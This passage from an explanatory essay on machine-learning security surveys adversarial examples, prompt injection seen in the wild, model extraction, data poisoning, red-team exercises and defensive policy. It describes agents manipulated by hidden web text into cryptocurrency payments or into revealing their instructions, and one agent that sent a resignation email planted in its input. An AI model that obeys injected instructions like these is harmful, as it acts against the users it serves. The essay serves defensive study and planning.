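One reading of these surveys is that companies neglect their models because they do not understand the danger. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees believed that only someone who had broken into the company's servers could use adversarial examples, although clients could send inputs to its model from outside. Many security analysts in the 2020 interviews assumed that popular machine learning software from large companies was already secure against such attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites an earlier study in which 24 percent of practitioners had heard of none of the common attacks, although almost two thirds rated security as important.

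Some people who understand the attacks very well still give them low priority. Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce a 2022 Twitter discussion in which Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, explained why adversarial examples were not the company's first concern. Konstantin Berlin, the head of the team, pointed out that many more common attacks already got past detectors and asked, "why prioritize this one?" He also bet that Sophos would block most of the published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher in the field, replied that the research still helped make attacks harder.

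Sophos could make that judgment because its staff knew about the attacks. A company that has never heard of them has made no such judgment, though by luck it may be right to leave its models unprotected. Several people interviewed by Mink and colleagues used models to forecast sales or other financial figures, and few outsiders have any reason to fool such models. The surveys provide good evidence that ignorance is common, but they do not show how much harm it does, because they counted tools, plans and knowledge rather than losses. Anderson's paper accepts that it is reasonable for companies to deal with more common threats first.

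### Attacks since 2025

Whether low priority is still reasonable depends on what attackers are doing, and they are now using prompt injection outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. In Anderson's terms these are threats, although the hidden text does not prove that any agent paid.

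Criminals are not the only ones who use prompt injection. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the Chinese company had been sending agents prompts that asked for local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described this as an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Those demonstrations add to the evidence of risk but not to the evidence of threat.

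Prompt injection also fits the claim that attackers prefer simple methods, since a person can write the text without computing anything. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) expresses doubt that practical attackers use gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it is not independent confirmation. Microsoft's red team, drawing on its own experience, reported in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better.

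The evidence on poisoning is much less certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that 26 percent of 3,000 security leaders polled by IO, a security and compliance company, said they had suffered such an attack. If Anderson and Siva Kumar are right that most companies would not notice poisoning, this figure is hard to trust. INSS (2026), an Israeli security institute, described how the Russian-linked Pravda Network places manipulated content on open websites, including Wikipedia, where developers may collect it for training. This method is also inexpensive, but its effect on any particular model is hard to measure.

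Copying a model takes a more systematic approach called model extraction, in which an attacker sends the model a great many questions and uses the answers to build an imitation. Google (2026) reported frequent extraction attacks by private companies but had seen no direct attacks on leading models by advanced persistent threats, the organized hacking groups that often work for governments. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reported more than 100,000 prompts aimed at copying the reasoning of Google's Gemini.

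Copying a model is closer to the algorithmic attacks Anderson expected than blurring a logo is. But it does not confirm his forecast, because he predicted that attackers would change methods when guessing stopped working, and a few guesses were never enough to copy a model.

Attackers also use AI against ordinary targets, not only against models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that AI was making attackers more productive at researching their victims, deceiving people and developing malware. In 2021, Anderson said he worried more about people equipped with machine learning than about AI hacking on its own, which he thought was at least five years away.

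By October 2026, defenders were testing ways to stop attacks by AI agents. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) described deceptive prompts that lure an attacker's agent toward decoys and dead ends. The prompts work because AI agents may follow instructions in the text they read. In tests, they cut the success of attacks by up to 91 percent and made a successful attack 23 times as expensive.

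## Red teaming, risk management and public policy

Anderson wants organizations to begin by attacking their own models. His red team at Microsoft started with what a model's builders feared most because, he told Security Unlocked, nobody knows that better than the builders.

### The Azure exercise

In February 2021, at the security conference USENIX Enigma, Anderson described a red-team exercise on a system that uses a model to assign hardware to requests in Microsoft's cloud. According to SoS-VO's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models*, a summary of a press report on the talk, the red team rebuilt the system offline and found adversarial examples that could cause a denial of service, in which a system can no longer serve its users.

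Suppose a request needs two processors, but a slightly altered version leads the model to assign 64. Enough of these requests would use up the hardware that other users need, even though the software never crashes and each request looks legitimate.

AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, probably describes the same exercise, since it also involves a team trying to disrupt an internal Azure service. According to the *Case Studies Page* that Microsoft compiled with the research organization MITRE, the team gathered information about the model, then used a valid account to find the model file and the training data. These let the team search for adversarial examples offline. It then sent the successful ones to the real service through an interface meant for other programs.

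Only the search required much knowledge of machine learning, and it depended on the account having permission to read the model file. Without that permission, the team would have had to work by trial and error from outside. In the abstract of his talk, Anderson called access control and permissions the most significant safeguard for ML systems. He also warned, according to SoS-VO, that a model is not safe just because outsiders can't reach it.

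The summary also recommends a sanity check to stop the model from assigning too much hardware. For example, a rule that no request of a certain kind may receive more than eight processors would work whichever input had fooled the model. The rule would not prevent the model's mistake, but it would limit how much hardware was wasted.

This was one exercise at one company, by a team that had permission and unusual expertise. It is good evidence that an attacker could have taken this route, but not that criminals are taking similar ones.

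### What to automate

Few companies have a team like Microsoft's. On Afternoon Cyber Tea, Anderson suggested automating simple checks to save experts' time. Software developers already do this with unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code on a known input and check the result. The tests run again whenever someone changes the code, so developers soon learn if a fix has broken something else.

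Anderson did not list the checks he meant for models, but a company might rerun its spam filter on deliberately misspelled messages after each retraining, or try known jailbreaks on its chatbot. Repeating the tests matters even more for a model than for ordinary code, because retraining can unintentionally change the model's answers. Experts could then look for failures that no one has written a test for, such as the one in the Azure exercise, which combined an ordinary account with a readable model file.

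Microsoft's red team had moved in this direction by 2021. Its leader, Will Pearce, had built a tool called Counterfit for his own work, and the company released it to the public. Anderson's 2023 advice matched what his employer, Robust Intelligence, was selling. But the comparison with unit tests is still sound, and a company can write many such tests itself.

Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They found that automation helps cover more of the possible failures, but that human judgment is still necessary. They also advise red teams to start from what a system can do and where people use it, much as Anderson started from what the builders most feared. Siva Kumar co-wrote the paper, so it is a later report from the program he and Anderson led rather than an independent test of it.

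### Objections to red teaming

Some of the strongest criticism of AI red teaming has come from people who organize it. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* reported that nearly 500 people tested AI models at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, where even newcomers found vulnerabilities. In February 2025, DEF CON and the University of Chicago published the first *Hackers' Almanack*, a report on the conference's findings. In it, Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, argued that public red teaming of an AI model is "not possible" because the documentation of what models are supposed to do is fragmented and includes inadequate evaluations. Testers can't easily show that a strange answer is a fault without an agreed purpose for the model.

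Axios' *AI security needs a rework, hacker group says* reported a second objection, that one-off exercises miss the "unknown unknowns". A team might find three ways into a system in two weeks without learning how many others exist.

AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* points out that a developer can dismiss any single bad answer, because nobody expects a model to be right every time. If a developer claims that its chatbot refuses 99 percent of harmful requests, one successful attack in 100 attempts is consistent with the claim, but ten in 100 independent attempts would be very hard to explain by chance. The organizers therefore asked for a representative set of examples instead of a single demonstration.

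These objections apply less to Anderson's kind of red teaming than to a public contest. His team worked on a particular product and asked its builders what must not happen, so everyone could agree on what counted as a failure. Proving a denial of service also doesn't require a large sample if the service actually stops. The objection about unknown failures still applies, because builders can only describe failures they have thought of.

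Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, had already complained that the term "red teaming" covered too many activities. They thought the practice could be valuable, but that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater". Both later helped write *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), which argues that AI red teams should join forces with the teams that have long tested ordinary computer security.

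Their evidence comes from a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. None of the conventional teams had attacked an AI component. All the AI teams had, but none reported the usual preparatory steps, such as agreeing on the scope or scanning the surrounding system. The team in the Azure exercise combined the two approaches to get from an ordinary account to an attack on the model.

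Sinha and colleagues would borrow rules of engagement from conventional security. These are agreed in advance and set what testers may attack, what legal protection they have and when they may publish. The opposing view is that AI differs so much from other software that such practices would impose the wrong structure on a young field. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care which part of a system is AI and take the easiest way in. They cite Anderson's paper with Apruzzese for this claim, so they add little independent support for it.

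Bullwinkel and colleagues published a month before the almanack, but they already agreed with much of its argument. They think securing an AI system is never complete, and they recommend repeated cycles of breaking and fixing to make attacks more expensive. Cattell likewise wanted to make any break "expensive and short lived". They disagree mainly over who keeps track of the flaws. Cattell wants a shared public system like Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the catalogue of known flaws in ordinary software, whereas a company's red team usually reports to the company.

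### Trust boundaries in practice

Since testing cannot find every flaw, Anderson also wants to limit what a fooled model can do. In *How do you Navigate AI Security in an Evolving Landscape?*, a 2023 interview published by the venture capital firm Unusual Ventures, he advised companies to treat a language model as an untrusted human user. If a company would not show data to a stranger, it should not give that data to a model that strangers can talk to.

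If a bank's chatbot can read every customer's records, a single successful prompt injection might expose them all. If the bank instead runs each lookup with the permissions of the logged-in customer, the chatbot is just as vulnerable to injection, but an attack can reveal only that customer's records.

Anderson would be equally suspicious of the model's output, which an attacker may have influenced. Software should check that output before passing it to another system. A program that runs whatever database command a chatbot writes could suffer the same damage that SQL injection used to cause.

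According to the *Case Studies Page*, the facial recognition company Clearview AI kept its private code behind a password, but a configuration mistake let anyone register an account. A security researcher who registered could reach working credentials and keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. An attacker with that access could have tampered with the training data. Defenses inside the model would not have kept the attacker out, because the failure was in ordinary access control.

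Permission limits offer less protection when an agent needs broad powers to be useful. In OpenAI's demonstration with the planted email, the agent had permission to send messages for its user, so a permission check would not have blocked the resignation. Asking the user to confirm the message might have stopped it, but people who have to confirm dozens of harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

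Training data needs a boundary too. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* tells developers to assume that an attacker has compromised both their data and its provider. This standard is hard to meet when training on the open web, which has millions of providers.

### Who is responsible

A boundary is of little use unless someone maintains it, and some engineers interviewed by Mink and colleagues had assumed that security staff were protecting their models. Anderson told Unusual Ventures that a company should be able to name the person responsible for its AI supply chain, the models, data and software it gets from others. He said it should also know who measures the risk of those components and what engineers and executives hear about that risk. He included the chief executive among those responsible.

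Anderson applied this to failures that involve no attacker as well. His example was Zillow, a property company that used a model to value and buy houses. He said the model was well built, but its data went out of date as the market moved. Zillow closed the project in 2021 after losing $304 million, and cut a quarter of its workforce. Better security would not have helped, but someone with clear responsibility for the model might have noticed the problem sooner.

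Anderson said that the most successful teams map every step in developing a model and score themselves on each. He suggested repeating this every six months. He gave no figures showing that these teams had fewer failures, and people who score their own work have a reason to be generous. Six months is also a long time for a product whose model changes every few weeks. The scores are probably most useful for finding steps that nobody has examined, while automated tests can catch changes between reviews.

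All this should happen inside the company's existing security program. Anderson told Security Unlocked that AI needs some special consideration but should not have its own security department, and he regretted that it was still a "special snowflake". The Azure exercise supports his view, because a separate AI department might have examined the model and overlooked the account.

### When a robust model is worth the cost

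Raff, Benaroch and Farris take this approach further in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They argue that most companies should start by changing the system around a model rather than making the model itself robust to adversarial examples, because system changes are cheaper and more reliable.

Their argument rests on a simple comparison. Let A be the accuracy of an ordinary model, p the share of its inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. They assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. The error rates are then

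ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + p = 1 − A + Ap

robust model: 1 − A + z

If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when z is less than Ap. For an ordinary model that is 95 percent accurate and faces attacks on 1 percent of its inputs, Ap is 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model must be more than 94.05 percent accurate to be better.

The savings from a robust model must also cover the cost of its training, which Raff and colleagues say can easily take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary training. At 94.5 percent accuracy, the robust model would avoid 4,500 errors per million inputs, saving $45,000 if each error costs $10. A company with few inputs might never recover the training cost.

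Raff and colleagues acknowledge that errors caused by attackers can be far more expensive than ordinary ones. An honest borrower who receives a loan by mistake may return the money, but a fraudster may have moved it abroad. If a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the robust model in the same example can give up about 8.7 percentage points of accuracy before it becomes the worse choice. Which model is better therefore depends heavily on figures that few companies have. Raff and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of predictions by hand to estimate how many inputs are attacks. But that share can rise quickly once an attack becomes known, so an old estimate may be misleading.

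For most companies, they prefer measures that make attacks harder without changing the model:

- **Access:** Require a credit card or a security key before anyone can query the model.
- **Rules:** Add handwritten checks that an attacker cannot get around by fooling the model.
- **Retraining:** Change the model regularly, so that an attack built against an old version may stop working.
- **Signed data:** Attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which reveals later tampering but not data that was bad from the start.

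One of Raff and colleagues' eight case studies is a fraud against a Chinese government tax office. Criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass its facial recognition check and obtained $77 million. The researchers would have required people to register in person and receive a cryptographic key, which would have made the face model much less important.

The antivirus product Cylance was a harder case because anyone could buy it, study its list of trusted files and paste text from that list into malware, which the product then accepted. The company could not restrict access to a product it sold to the public, so a more robust model was one of the few remedies available. The authors also make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. Like Anderson, they expect attacks on models to become more attractive as easier methods stop working, so they want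 every company to include robustness in its long-term plans.

Some of Raff and colleagues' judgments are now dated. They thought that stealing a model would rarely be worth the trouble, but by 2026 Google was reporting frequent extraction attacks. None of their eight cases involves an agent that obeys instructions hidden in text. Raff also has ties to Anderson, having chaired the 2021 edition of a conference that Anderson cofounded. Even so, Raff and colleagues quantify a choice that Anderson discusses only in general terms in his interviews.

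### A common vocabulary and the reporting of flaws

Anderson has contributed to public policy largely by helping to name and classify attacks. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which the company released with MITRE, with contributions from 11 organizations. The matrix followed the format of ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' methods that security analysts already used. Microsoft and MITRE list Anderson as a contributor to the matrix.

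The NIST survey he later helped write also serves this purpose. Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by what the attacker wants: to make a model unavailable, to make it produce wrong outputs or to extract private information. For models that generate text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse, as when someone gets a chatbot to help with a cyberattack. The 2025 edition has an index of attacks so that other documents can refer to them consistently. The survey does not require companies to run tests, but the index makes it easier for those that do to compare their results with others'.

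Two of the survey's six authors, Anderson and Alie Fordyce, worked at Cisco, where they wrote a blog post about it. In the post, Anderson says that taxonomies help with "communication and collaboration in a field that's moving very quickly". They also recommend scanning for vulnerabilities and detecting prompt injection in real time, and Cisco sold products for both.

Anderson's recommendation to use a detector differs from his view in 2021, when he told Security Unlocked that tools for detecting attacks on models were perhaps premature. Prompt injection had since become a practical concern, which is a good reason to change his mind, but he had also gone to work for companies that sold such tools. His advice on permissions and named owners is easier to take at face value because a company can follow much of it without buying anything from those vendors.

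Classification also helps people report flaws. With ordinary software, a researcher usually tells the maker privately, the maker issues a patch, and the details then become public. In *Securing AI*, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, expects patches for machine learning to be slower and less complete. It therefore wants reports to emphasize other ways to limit the damage, and to reach a model's users as well as its maker. A customer who cannot get a patch may still be able to reduce the model's permissions.

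Telling more people about a flaw that nobody can fix also gives attackers more time to use it. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest that some flaws may need to be kept secret for longer, with more coordination among the affected companies. In one case they describe, researchers told OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its models. OpenAI fixed the problem, but Google later released models with the same weakness. A shared reporting system might have prevented this if Google had acted on the report.

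### Regulation before or after an incident

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team test results to the government. Anderson told Unusual Ventures the following month that it was "not binding legislation, but a harbinger of things that might come". He advised companies to prepare by answering his questions about ownership and scoring their own development process, and said this work was worth doing even without a law. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, leaving little benefit for any company that had prepared only to comply with it.

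The last chapter of his book with Siva Kumar is called "The Big One", and O'Reilly lists sections in it titled "Waiting for the Big One", "The Aftermath" and "Race to AI Safety". Governments often regulate after a disaster, when the public is paying attention and the damage is easy to see. But if most companies would not notice poisoned data, as Anderson and Siva Kumar believe, serious harm from attacks on models could build up without a single event that forces anyone to act.

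In 2021 Anderson saw a rare opportunity to decide how to manage the risk before attacks became common. He thought it was easier to address general questions of risk management early than to prepare defenses against particular attacks. The same distinction is useful for lawmakers, because a requirement for a responsible person and regular testing can remain useful when attackers change their methods, but a rule mandating a particular filter may be out of date before it takes effect.
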